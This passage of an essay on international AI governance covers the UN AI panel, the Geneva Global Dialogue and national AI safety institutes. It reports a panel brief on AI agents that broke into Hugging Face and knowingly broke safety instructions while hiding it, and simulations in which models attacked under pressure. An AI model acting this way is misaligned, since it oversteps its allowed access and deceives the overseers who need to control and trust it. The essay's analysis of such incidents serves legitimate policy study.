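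It is hard to show that anyone acted on the report. Bengio was also one of the chairs who drafted the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, so he could bring the report's ideas directly into European rules, but the code's drafters had many other sources. The United States had supported the first edition but declined to back the 2026 edition, Time magazine reported.

### The UN panel and its first brief

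The UN set up its own scientific panel on AI separately from the summits. Secretary-General António Guterres created an advisory body on AI in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, partly because 118 countries had no part in any major international process on AI governance, according to Fudan University. A year later, the advisory body proposed a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments. The General Assembly established both by consensus in August 2025.

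Guterres proposed the panel's 40 members, who come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The Associated Press reported a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States had earlier allowed the Assembly to create the panel. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

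The panel's preliminary report came out on July 1. The members wrote it in three months (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) lists seven subjects, including AI science, the economy, human rights and child safety, so the panel covers much more than Bengio's other report. A full report is due in 2027.

The panel's first shorter brief, on September 21, examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. It found a combination of three conditions: a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel's deeper worry is that current training methods can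 produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* offers options from aviation and nuclear power, but it makes no recommendations and does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel's brief attributes to the model what resulted from its developer's choices. In their view, OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, which made a harmful shortcut predictable. They think governments should hold the company liable rather than look for a technical fix.

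They are right that OpenAI is responsible, and the brief itself attributes the agents' behavior to deliberate corporate choices. But the model matters too. In the British institute's simulations, three OpenAI models faced similar pressure and attacked in 0%, 6% and 29% of runs. Even allowing for the doubts about simulation, the environment alone does not explain that difference. A court would also need this kind of evidence to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

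### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Governments meet regularly at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries took part. The panel must present its findings at each meeting.

Governments disagreed about the purpose of the rules. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, while neither Japan's statement nor the joint statement of China and the G77, a large group of developing countries, mentioned human rights. EJIL: Talk! considers wider access to AI the one recurring theme that might lead to commitments, much as it did at the New Delhi summit.

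The meeting produced an 18-page summary by its chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, but no agreement between governments. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard for participants to agree on anything substantial.

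The next Dialogue will be in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. Its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have the harder task of getting governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These understandings will feed into a UN review that September.

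So far the UN bodies have attracted more attention than action. Two days after the panel's brief came out, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France called the meeting, and Michael Kratsios warned there against any drift toward global governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that 128 of 194 speeches in that month's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier. No government or company is known to have changed a rule or a product because of the panel.

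### How durable the institutes are

Supporters can plausibly call the institutes the most lasting result of the summits. The British one has worked under three prime ministers from two parties, and CAISI survived a change of president. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would also advise the British government's AI Taskforce on security, which gives the institute a way to bring its findings to ministers. By contrast, ministers never produced the joint risk thresholds they had hoped to propose after the Seoul summit.

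National politics is a serious threat to the institutes but has affected them unevenly. Britain removed "safety" from its institute's name, yet the Astra study is about whether a model obeys its instructions, a subject as central to AI safety as any. In the United States, the pause in CAISI's reports was a deeper change than Britain's renaming.

The institutes also depend on the companies they test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the British institute's early access to models has been under threat, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. An institute that needs a developer's permission has a reason to be lenient. The Astra report suggests that the British institute has not been lenient, and OpenAI continued to give it access. But one company's willingness to do so is weak protection, especially when nearly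 all the leading developers are American and Washington could discourage them from sharing models abroad.

A legal right to access models would help. The EU, a member of the network, already has one. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. But a company that hands over a model under legal threat may provide only the minimum, whereas OpenAI voluntarily gave the British testers Astra's full reasoning, which it normally hides from customers. Britain could require basic access by law and keep negotiating for the rest. It would have less leverage than the EU, because a developer that disliked the law could delay its British launches by a few months and lose relatively little.
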